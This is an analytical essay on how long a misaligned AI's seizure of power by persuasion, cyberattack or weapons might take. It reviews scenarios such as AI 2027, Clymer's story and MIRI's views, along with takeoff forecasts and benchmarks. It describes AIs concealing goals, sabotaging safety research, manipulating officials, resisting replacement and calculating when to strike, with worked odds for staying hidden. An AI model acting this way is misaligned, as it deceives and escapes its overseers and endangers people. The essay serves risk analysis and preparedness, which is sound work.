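# Timescales of AI seizures of power by persuasion, cyberattack and weapons

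## The three routes to power and how their speed is measured

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers and users wanted it to have. If it became capable enough, it might have reason to take control from the people who could switch it off or change its goals. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes the end point as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely". How long this would take matters because a government can do more with five years' warning than with five hours'.

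A seizure of power means gaining control over decisions, whether by consent, intrusion or force, so that others can no longer take that control back. The definition includes consent because a takeover need not look like an attack. A parliament might lawfully hand its budget to an AI, then find some years later that nobody left in the ministry can run the budget without the AI and that voting to take back control has no effect.

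On the persuasion route, an AI gains power mainly through people who come to support it, obey it or delegate to it. For example, a president's staff might stop checking their AI adviser's drafts and then start signing them. On the cyber route, an AI gains power mainly by taking unauthorized control of computer systems, such as by copying itself onto thousands of servers and locking the operators of a payment network out. On the weapons route, it gains power mainly by causing or threatening physical destruction. It might, for instance, get a laboratory to produce a pathogen and threaten to release it.

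Some people think persuasion would be enough by itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the claim that a system with a perfect understanding of human thinking would gain vast power just by sending emails or posting on social media. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, the persuasion route opens first. Both claims are expectations, and neither comes with a measurement.

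Most published plans mix the routes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI seeking control might want. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, summarizes the list. Social manipulation lets the AI escape human control and win supporters. Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research produces military force, and the other three (strategy, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence) support the rest. The name of a route therefore identifies only the main means the AI uses. A weapons plan that depends on persuading a chemist to help, for example, takes at least as long as the persuasion.

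Bostrom counts an AI as having one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization in that field. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the same guide quotes, doubted that greater intelligence leads to power at all. He pointed out that animals' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without making the animals spectacularly more powerful.

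### Preparation, execution, consolidation and reaction

Each route has the same three phases. Preparation time runs from the first step of a plan to the first act its targets could not overlook. Execution time runs from that act to the outcome. Consolidation time runs from the outcome to a hold on power that no longer depends on surprise. Bostrom's scenario has a similar division between covert preparation, in which the AI pretends to be cooperative, and overt implementation.

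The speed of an attack has to be compared with the defenders' reaction time, which is the time they need to notice, understand, decide and act. Suppose an AI spends eighteen months collecting passwords and befriending system administrators, then shuts a government out of its own networks in five hours. If nobody discovers the preparation, the government can't use those eighteen months to defend itself. If it then needs two days to work out what has happened and agree on a response, the comparison that matters is five hours against two days.

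The defenders have a second chance to stop an intruder who is still consolidating control. Engineers may rebuild the networks from backups, or soldiers may refuse orders from whoever now controls the command system. If the intruder takes control in five hours but needs three months to secure it, defenders who take two days to react still have time to respond, provided that they can communicate and still have some forces or systems under their command.

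Execution can take months and still outpace the response. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of being detected and sequenced. Even though people could see it coming, 100 days was too little time to organize vaccines and lockdowns. At the other extreme, the paper warns that accidents in automated warfare could escalate before any human has the chance to step in.

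The persuasion route fits these phases least well. If millions of people gradually come to rely on an AI's advice, there may never be an act that its targets would be certain to notice. The preparation would continue in full view until someone tried to reverse a decision and found that they couldn't.

### Why faster thinking does not make a plan equally fast

AI systems can already do some intellectual work far faster than people, but this does not shorten every human timetable by the same factor. A sequence of steps takes at least as long as its slowest step, called the rate-limiting step, however fast the others become.

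Suppose a plan needs 100 days of thinking and 60 days of waiting for people to answer or experiments to finish, for a total of 160 days. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the thinking to about two and a half hours but doesn't shorten the waiting, so the plan still takes about 60 days. Dividing the whole 160 days by a thousand would give a mistaken estimate of just under four hours.

| Speed-up of the thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
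|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 60 days | 160 days |
| 10 times | 10 days | 60 days | 70 days |
| 100 times | 1 day | 60 days | 61 days |
| 1,000 times | 2.4 hours | 60 days | 60.1 days |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up. Making the planner another hundred times faster saves less than ten more days. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. Total time equals the time for the part that speeds up, divided by the speed-up factor, plus the time for the part that doesn't. Faster thinking can make this plan at most about 2.7 times as fast, since 160 divided by 60 is 2.67.

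The writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection against rapid AI progress in general. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on speed, reports his view that faster thought can't accelerate progress all that much because progress will soon bottleneck on slower processes. Hendrycks and colleagues' overview describes a case that shows the difference between fast design and the slower steps that follow. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that may be deadlier than any known agent. Those six hours covered only the design, not buying precursors, making any of the substances, or testing which ones work.

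Still, the minimum time applies to one particular plan, and a cleverer planner may find a faster one. It might run twenty experiments at once where a human team would run them in sequence, use a simulation to skip experiments that would fail, or bribe a supplier who already has the material in stock. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months, which is still far longer than hours.

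Shorter preparation also helps an attacker stay hidden. With a hypothetical 1 percent risk of discovery each day, a plan would have a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed for 160 days and a 55 percent chance for 60 days. Real risks would vary from day to day. An AI is probably less exposed while thinking inside a data centre than while waiting on suppliers and accomplices, so cutting the thinking time may reduce the risk of discovery by less than this calculation implies.

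### What "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean

The account so far assumes that the AI's ability stays fixed while its plan unfolds, but that ability may grow. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people, and a fast takeoff happens within days to months.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a slow one as taking decades or centuries. He modeled the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). After a point he called crossover, most of the improvement comes from the AI's own work, so optimization power grows along with the system's intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear if recalcitrance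 rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel.

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* questions this conclusion. It argues that his weakest assumption is that strong effort before crossover will either cause explosive growth by itself or leave crossover close. Google's employees, for example, use the search engine they improve, but a 10 percent faster search saves them perhaps 0.05 percent of their working time, so the feedback loop has little effect.

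Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure the speed of takeoff by economic growth. By his definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in a piece for the research group AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one, and so on. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19 percent. So even in Christiano's "slow" world, the economy grows several times faster than people are used to, and then speeds up further.

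His test depends on the order of the doublings and not on how long they take, so a change that took millennia can count as more abrupt than a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for periods that would fail the test, meaning that output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a span four times as long. He found two. One ran from 4000 to 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years. The other, based on sparser records, ran from 10,000 to 4000 BC and appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture.

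The reverse also happens. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Four years before that year begins, AI output is a little over 1 percent of human output. Total output also doubles over those four years, once some ordinary human growth is added, so the takeoff counts as slow even though AI output rises from about 1 percent to 300 percent of human output in five years.

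Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a different measure, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. People had been calling this kind of takeoff "slow", which Davidson considered a misnomer. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, fast takeoff means days or weeks. "Slow takeoff" can therefore mean three years or three centuries, and readers learn very little from the phrase unless it comes with a number.

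Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, argues that the word "slow" is harmful because policymakers will take it to mean they have more time. He prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". He argues that a smooth takeoff might well arrive sooner in calendar time than a sharp one, since each generation of AI helps to build the next.

Gradual loss of control is a separate process in which decisions shift from humans to AI over years or decades, with no single moment of takeover. It concerns who makes decisions, whereas takeoff concerns what AI can do, so the two can proceed at different speeds. Institutions might keep handing decisions to AI for twenty years even if it stopped improving tomorrow. AI's abilities could also rise smoothly for a decade until one system pulled ahead of its rivals and seized power in an afternoon.

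### What the evidence consists of

No AI has seized power, so nobody can measure how long it takes. Every estimate is based on an analogy with something humans have done, a measurement of one part of the process, or a forecast.

Only written scenarios cover a takeover from beginning to end, but their writers chose the dates. Forecasts of AI capability can at least be proved wrong, but they predict what systems will be able to do, not how long a system would need to take control using those abilities.

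Experiments on persuasion can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion and how much of that shift remains weeks later, but moving a few points on a questionnaire is not the same as obeying someone. Surveys that run for years can catch slower changes, though they rarely isolate the cause, and people who are afraid may misreport what they think. Case files on recruitment and state influence operations involve real commitments and adversaries, but they overrepresent exposed operations. Histories of coups and uprisings offer many dated cases, all with human leaders who needed to sleep, trust each other and appear in person.

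The times recorded for computer worms and network intrusions are probably the most reliable figures available. But they measure how fast code spreads from machine to machine, and a compromised machine gives its intruder power only if somebody's decisions depend on it. Covert operations and weapons programmes show how long secret preparation and physical production have taken, but their timetables also reflect budgets, politics and how urgently a government wanted the result. Records of reaction times come mostly from emergencies in which officials could trust their advisers and telephones, whereas a misaligned AI might have compromised both before the emergency began.

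## What written takeover scenarios assume about time

Anyone who writes a takeover story has to decide what the AI does first, what it has to wait for and what could stop it. Together, these decisions form a theory of how takeover works. Even if the dates are invented, readers can ask whether each step needs the one before it and whether the slowest step could go faster.

*Superintelligence 8* lists four phases in Bostrom's scenario. First, researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvement and acquires whichever superpowers it still lacks. The last two phases are covert preparation and overt implementation, so Bostrom's AI is already far more capable than people when it makes its plan. In the most detailed later stories, the deception starts sooner, while the AI is an excellent researcher that its developers could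 still switch off.

### Why an AI that expects resistance would hide

The AI in *Superintelligence* pretends to be cooperative so that its programmers won't shut it down. An AI that attacks openly and loses probably won't get a second attempt. Behaving well lets an AI keep its access to computers, money and people, and usually gain more of each. If it is growing stronger relative to its opponents, it does better to attack later.

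Waiting is risky, though, because someone may catch the AI. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of winning an open fight today and would have a 60 percent chance next month, but each month there is a 5 percent chance that someone exposes it and shuts it down. Waiting a month gives it an overall chance of 0.95 times 60 percent, or 57 percent, so waiting is better. Now suppose its chance has grown to 95 percent and another month would add only one point. Waiting would give it 0.95 times 96 percent, or about 91 percent, so attacking now is better.

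These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the AI cares whether it wins but not when. Still, it shows that an AI stays hidden as long as its strength grows fast enough to make up for the danger of waiting. The hidden phase may last for years if waiting is safe, even for an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, but danger may lead the AI to attack early and at worse odds.

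An AI planning a takeover risks discovery, but a rival AI might also become strong enough to stop it, or its developers might replace it with a newer model that has different goals. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 works for a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because the company will let it design its successor as long as it seems trustworthy. It plans to give that successor, Agent-5, the goal of serving Agent-4.

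The argument for hiding also depends on the AI being able to keep a secret, which Agent-4 doesn't do very well. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. In October, a whistleblower tells the press, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. If two of the six had voted the other way, the takeover would have ended during preparation, before Agent-4 did anything the public could see. OpenBrain's leaders go ahead partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

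This reasoning applies to humans as well as AI. Earlier in the same scenario, Chinese spies who have spent years inside OpenBrain steal one of its models, and the active part of the theft takes under two hours. Real covert operations have also followed long preparation with quick action.

### Clymer's two years

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, is a story that runs from February 2025 to January 2027. He calls it his worst nightmare and doesn't offer it as a prediction. Most of its dates have passed, but the gaps between them still show which events he thinks have to wait for others.

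In the story, a company trains a model called U3, which hides its aims and for some months only gets better at AI research. In March 2026 it secretly takes control of the company's computers and begins to prepare an attack. About four months later, two weeks into a war it provoked between the United States and China, it releases biological weapons. (Clymer's dates for the war and the release conflict by a few weeks.) By January 2027 only 3 percent of humanity is alive.

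U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, could have taken power by persuasion. Governments and companies were already adopting AI quickly, and in time they might have put U3 in charge of their armies and factories. But Clymer writes that U3 "can't wait for human decisions", which move slowly through memos and committees, because rival AIs are growing more capable and more numerous every day. U3 therefore picks a more violent plan than it would have liked.

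The plan still takes months. U3 eventually works at around a thousand times the speed of human experts, but many laboratory experiments need days to finish, and Clymer calls these delays its biggest bottleneck. To reduce them, U3 runs thousands of tests in parallel and replaces others with simulations. It takes four months to complete the hardest piece of biology in the plan, which researchers in 2024 thought was at least a decade away. That is about thirty times faster than they expected, a much smaller speedup than U3's thousandfold advantage in working speed.

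After the release, hospitals begin to fill within days and most of the economy stops within a month. U3 reveals itself to heads of state only when about 20 percent of the world's population is dead. For weeks, governments know they are under attack but not who is responsible, and they lose some of their time to respond because they suspect the wrong attackers.

The slowest part of the story is consolidation after the victory, which takes four years, compared with roughly six months for the takeover itself. U3 has no workforce of its own, so it recruits survivors to run its factories and needs them until robots outnumber human workers in 2031.

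### A strike that comes after the takeover

The race ending of *AI 2027*, which follows from that 6–4 vote, reverses this order. Most of the consolidation happens before anyone attacks.

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain starts using its AI Agent-5 in November 2027. By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to it directly, and nearly all of them do so for hours every day. AI 2027 says Agent-5 might already be able to launch an open coup, but this would be risky because people could probably still "pull the plug". Agent-5 instead goes on giving good advice and trading favours. The public gets access in 2028. Later that year Agent-5 persuades American generals that only AI-run weapons can match China's, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single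 new AI, Consensus-1, which serves their goals rather than those of the two countries. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 attacks with biological weapons, and most people die within hours.

In the takeover scenario, preparation lasts about two years and nine months, counted from Agent-4's first scheming in September 2027, and the visible attack lasts less than a day. But *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. If that is right, the seizure of power takes about four months and happens through persuasion. The strike two and a half years later only removes people who had already lost the ability to reverse anything. A government trained to respond within an hour of an attack would therefore still respond too late to regain control.

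AI 2027 says its story, in which persuasion works in four months, would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 has few people to win over, most of them already want to believe that it's safe, and its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. The timetable therefore depends on how quickly busy officials come to rely on an adviser that keeps being right. "Within a few months" is a guess, and other research on persuasion and recruitment provides more direct evidence about it than the story can.

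After 2027, the pace depends on physical construction. AI 2027 estimates that an autonomous robot economy would double in size in about a year at first, and somewhat faster while it could still trade with people. Consensus-1 has no need to hurry, because it has no rival, has captured the institutions that might have stopped it, and grows stronger every month. By the calculation above, an AI in that position should wait, and AI 2027 says that Consensus-1 waits unusually long by human standards.

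During 2027, before the takeover, the AIs in *AI 2027* go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. *AI 2027* estimates that this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Its main forecasts have since moved later.

### How long the AI would need people

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that a superintelligent AI would give no cause for concern until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. Any visible activity before then would probably be meant to distract people or cause chaos. But MIRI expects the AI to depend on humans only briefly to keep things running. By the time it strikes, people will have handed much of their infrastructure to AI for ordinary economic reasons, and the AI can pay or manipulate them to build the rest.

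Clymer has the AI depend on human workers for years, so this is a real disagreement about how quickly machines can make more machines. MIRI's example is algae, which are in effect solar-powered factories that copy themselves and can double in less than a day. Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings, which is ten days at one doubling a day and ten years at one a year, the starting rate in *AI 2027*. Algae prove that fast replication is possible, but they don't show how long an AI would take to design organisms or machines that copy themselves as fast and can also do the work of a power station crew, and MIRI gives no figure for that.

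MIRI considers it fairly hopeless to predict the details of a takeover, but thinks concrete stories are useful for correcting false assumptions, such as the belief that governments would have time to respond. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, are confident that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but much less confident about how or when. Yudkowsky had earlier sketched a plan in which a weapon spreads unseen around the world and then acts everywhere at once on a timer, so the attack itself would take almost no time.

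### Takeovers without a strike

In other scenarios nobody attacks. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "flash economy" in which several AI systems become superintelligent within months of a breakthrough, divide the world among themselves and take over whole industries. During the first year people get free housing, food and luxury goods. By the second year everyone depends on the machine economy, any state that tries to slow it down falls behind, and nobody could close the factories by force. Humans die out later, as the machines use up farmland, water and eventually oxygen. So even after a sudden jump in ability, the handover can take a year or two and happen in full view.

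Christiano's *What failure looks like* has two parts, both of which assume gradual AI progress. In the first, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people want, such as less crime. People lose control gradually, so the loss has no specific date. The AIs don't need to be especially good at seizing power because people give it to them.

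In the second part, the AIs have come to want influence, and they behave well because misbehaviour would get them shut down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some of them to fail. Their failures set off others faster than people can repair them, and the AIs end up in power. The collapse is rapid but follows years of gradual deployment, and its timing depends on the outside shock.

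A scenario in which an AI takes over across ten years has to include a reason why people keep using it after they see malfunctions, scandals and perhaps small disasters. A scenario in which the AI takes over within days of becoming dangerous doesn't need one, because nobody has time to object. The usual reason in slow scenarios is competition. Anyone who stops using the AI loses money or falls behind a rival, and quick repairs make each fault look solved. The competitive pressure has to be stronger when the warnings are more alarming.

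In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes two academic versions of the slow scenario. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in the economy, fills the culture with its own products and runs the state, until institutions no longer need human participation and stop serving human interests. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, which arrive as one abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until it collapses. That collapse might be quick even though the build-up is long, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence without a sudden breakdown.

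| Scenario | Routes | Preparation time | Execution time | Assumed pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Any of the three | No length given | No length given | Fast or moderate: minutes to years |
| Clymer | Cyber, then weapons | About 4 months from the first break-in | About 6 months | Top researcher to 1,000 times expert speed within months |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Persuasion, then weapons | About 2 years 9 months, with control lost after about 4 months | Hours | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in 9 months |
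| MIRI | Persuasion and weapons | Until success looks certain | Possibly very short | Superintelligence already exists |
| Critch, flash economy | Persuasion, through economic dependence | 1 to 2 years, in the open | No strike | Superintelligence within months |
| Christiano, part 1 | Persuasion, through delegation | Years | No strike | Gradual |
| Christiano, part 2 | Delegation, then cascading failures | Years | Rapid, no figure | Gradual |
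| Kulveit and colleagues | Persuasion, through delegation | No dates given | No strike | Gradual |
| Kasirzadeh | Several harms at once | No dates given | Collapse, no figure | Gradual |

The long times in the table mostly come from stories in which people hand over power, and the short ones from stories in which an AI uses force. This distinction predicts the length of a takeover better than the pace of AI progress does. Clymer's scenario and *AI 2027* both assume that AI becomes superhuman within months, yet one attack comes after four months and the other after nearly three years. The main difference is how dangerous each AI thinks it is to wait.

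### Defenders with advanced AI

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts for the sake of argument that technology gives humanity enormous new powers within a few years, and asks what happens if both sides get them. He calls the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes it, and makes the same objection to takeovers by cyberattack and by superhuman persuasion.

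The scenario gives him some support. Its doctors can cure most diseases by late 2029, months before the attack, so the population that Consensus-1 infects has far better medicine than people have today. If defences improve as fast as weapons, an AI's chance of winning an open fight may never get high enough for it to risk an attack.

But by 2030 in *AI 2027*, the defenders have no strong AI of their own. Consensus-1 has replaced the American and Chinese systems, and the institutions that might check it independently already take their advice from it. Buterin's objection therefore depends on whether anyone still has a powerful AI that the attacker hasn't corrupted or made a deal with. In early 2028, the scenario's Chinese AI sees exactly what Agent-5 is doing and bargains with it instead of warning anyone.

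*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its American competitors. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. At the speed that *AI 2027* assumes for September 2027, a company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a rival still one month behind would be missing about four years of ordinary research.

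Strong defenders might also prompt an earlier attack. In Clymer's story, AIs that are loyal to their makers warn that U3 is misaligned. Officials dismiss this as jealousy from lagging companies, and U3 decides that letting these AIs grow is too dangerous. Defensive AI would help most if people acted on its warnings before the attacker decided it had to attack.

### Experiments, factories and human helpers

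Sceptics also complain that the scenarios skip the practical work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. These projects needed special materials, precise machinery, repeated tests and skills learned only on the job. An AI that had to develop an entirely new weapon would need all of these too, and would have to get them in secret. It would also need helpers, and a human front man could turn on it. A government could freeze its bank accounts.

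Defenders of the scenarios answer that a better planner needs fewer experiments, much as an expert finishes a video game far sooner than a good player. They add that an AI could consider many technologies and would need only one that could be developed quickly. These arguments seem right, but they don't establish how long the work would take. One defender estimated that going from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots would take between a day and five years. The longest time is about 1,800 times the shortest and would give governments time to hold an election.

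Clymer expects some readers to object that the experiments would take too long or that states would find some way to respond. He admits that his guesses are probably wildly off, and tells these readers to remember the difference between a blogger on a Sunday afternoon and an AI with vast computing power. But that reply applies equally well to a takeover in four months, four days or four hours, so it isn't a reason to believe any of these timescales.

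The practical objection is weaker against *AI 2027*. Its factories are built openly over about two years, with government permission, trillions of dollars from investors and paid human workers. An AI that has won people over can use their supply chains and laboratories openly. Persuasion adds years at the start of the scenario but removes much of the practical difficulty later.

### Would people stand by during a slow takeover?

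Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes nearly the opposite complaint about the gradual scenarios. He credits Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group with bringing the economy, culture and politics into the discussion. But in their accounts, the harms only make each other worse, and hardly anyone fights back. He thinks they leave out how people interpret a new technology, organize for or against it and change its course.

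His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. He also expects countries to move at different speeds because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. A steady loss of control at the same pace worldwide therefore looks unlikely. Some countries might reverse course while others continued, or a long, gradual change might suddenly turn into open conflict.

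The historical record only partly supports Jedlička, who acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also expects that people whose jobs depend on AI would organize to defend it and that others would grow attached to AI companions, both of which could speed up the handover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a security apparatus equipped with AI would contain a revolt, though Jedlička says they treat the possibility only in passing. Their argument is also stronger for late in the process than for early on, when the police and the army still consist mostly of people who might share the protesters' grievances.

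In *AI 2027*, public and political opposition doesn't change the committee's vote. By July 2027, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and in October Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. Whether a real backlash would do better depends on how quickly it could lead to a binding decision, and the scenario allows only a few weeks for that.

Jedlička himself proposes that people may bring about a sudden change in society before transformative AI exists, because they expect it to arrive soon. He calls this a "social singularity". If enough people believed they were about to lose their work or their say in government, conflict could start while AI was still advancing gradually. The conflict might expose a hidden AI and get it shut down, or it might be the kind of shock after which, in the second part of Christiano's story, people never regain control.

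## Forecasts of how fast AI capability will rise

Clymer's story and *AI 2027* both depend on AI improving from an excellent researcher to something far beyond any human within months. If that took three weeks, ministries would have no time to start relying on the AI before it far surpassed their staff. Over fifteen years, officials would spend half their careers relying on AI, and much of the handover might happen before AI became that capable.

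### How AI speeds up AI research

AI companies improve their models by coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and training a new model with whatever worked. AI now does part of this work, so a better model helps build the next one sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they call a runaway version an intelligence explosion.

Whether the feedback loop in AI improvement runs away depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. If a 10 percent better model helps its makers find another 4 percent, which leads to another 1.6 percent, the gains shrink and add up to roughly 17 percent. If the 10 percent led to 12 percent and then 14.4 percent, the gains would keep growing until something else stopped them.

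Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In a rough calculation from September 2026, they found that the loops were too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves but appeared to be strengthening. They also allow for the possibility that AI improves on AI research benchmarks without improving at broader work. A company's AI might then improve rapidly on the company's own tests while becoming hardly any better at persuading a cabinet minister.

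Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In his simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without bringing runaway self-improvement any closer. Companies that share their improvements can have a runaway together even if none could alone, so studying one company at a time might miss it.

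Several things could slow the loop. Experiments need chips, and new chips need factories that take years to build. Software can improve on existing chips, but Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether finding better algorithms also requires fast-growing computing power, and whether training time could be another bottleneck. A computer can check a proof or a program at once, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so useful training data may also run short.

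### A takeoff model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, simulates this loop with a mathematical model. Its inputs include the growth of a company's computing power, the amount of research the company's staff can do and the help they get from AI. The model combines computing power and software improvements into "effective compute", roughly the computing power that older methods would have needed to produce an equally good AI. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and does more of the research, which raises effective compute further.

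The simulation has three stages. The first covers coding and ends when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In the third, these AI researchers build better ones, and AI comes to outperform top experts at virtually everything.

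Running the AI Futures model many times with different inputs produces a wide range of dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticized the model's complexity in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. One of the 33 controls whether AI's progress on longer tasks keeps accelerating, and changing it could move the end of the coding stage from 2028 to 2049.

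For the last stage, Eth and Davidson concentrate on one quantity, the returns to software research. It counts how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. (The six months is an invented starting point.) The times for ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, are then:

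| Returns to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | About 12 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | About 3 years |
| 2.0 | 29 percent shorter | About 20 months |

Raising the returns from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the wait from twelve years to three. Economists would struggle to measure a difference that small, yet it can determine whether AI progress explodes or fades.

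The bottom row also has a problem, because its tenth doubling would take about eight days. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent models neglect "generation time", the time needed to go once around the loop. Growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If a company still needs three months to train each new model, it can't have a better AI researcher every eight days. Progress might still be faster than exponential.

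### What benchmarks measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's figures rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four months in recent years. Models then became too capable for the test, which METR considered unreliable above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that long.

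In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff judged useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness could hold back the whole loop.

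Time horizons depend heavily on the type of task. The AI safety group Redwood Research estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He reports that the length of real research tasks AI could do at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Redwood Research finds a smaller gap and doesn't see it widening quickly. If the real tasks AI can do stay a third as long as the METR tasks it can do, and both lengths double every four months, AI reaches each length about six months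 later in real work. If the gap keeps widening, the delay grows, and benchmarks also overstate how fast AI is improving at real work.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. That month, Epoch estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the recent rise looks fast but steady. But high scores don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

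The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027* against events and found overall progress running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts points out that this figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress fell furthest short of the scenario in the speed-up of AI research, which matters most for takeoff and was estimated at only 17 percent of the prediction. AI companies' revenue later overtook the forecast.

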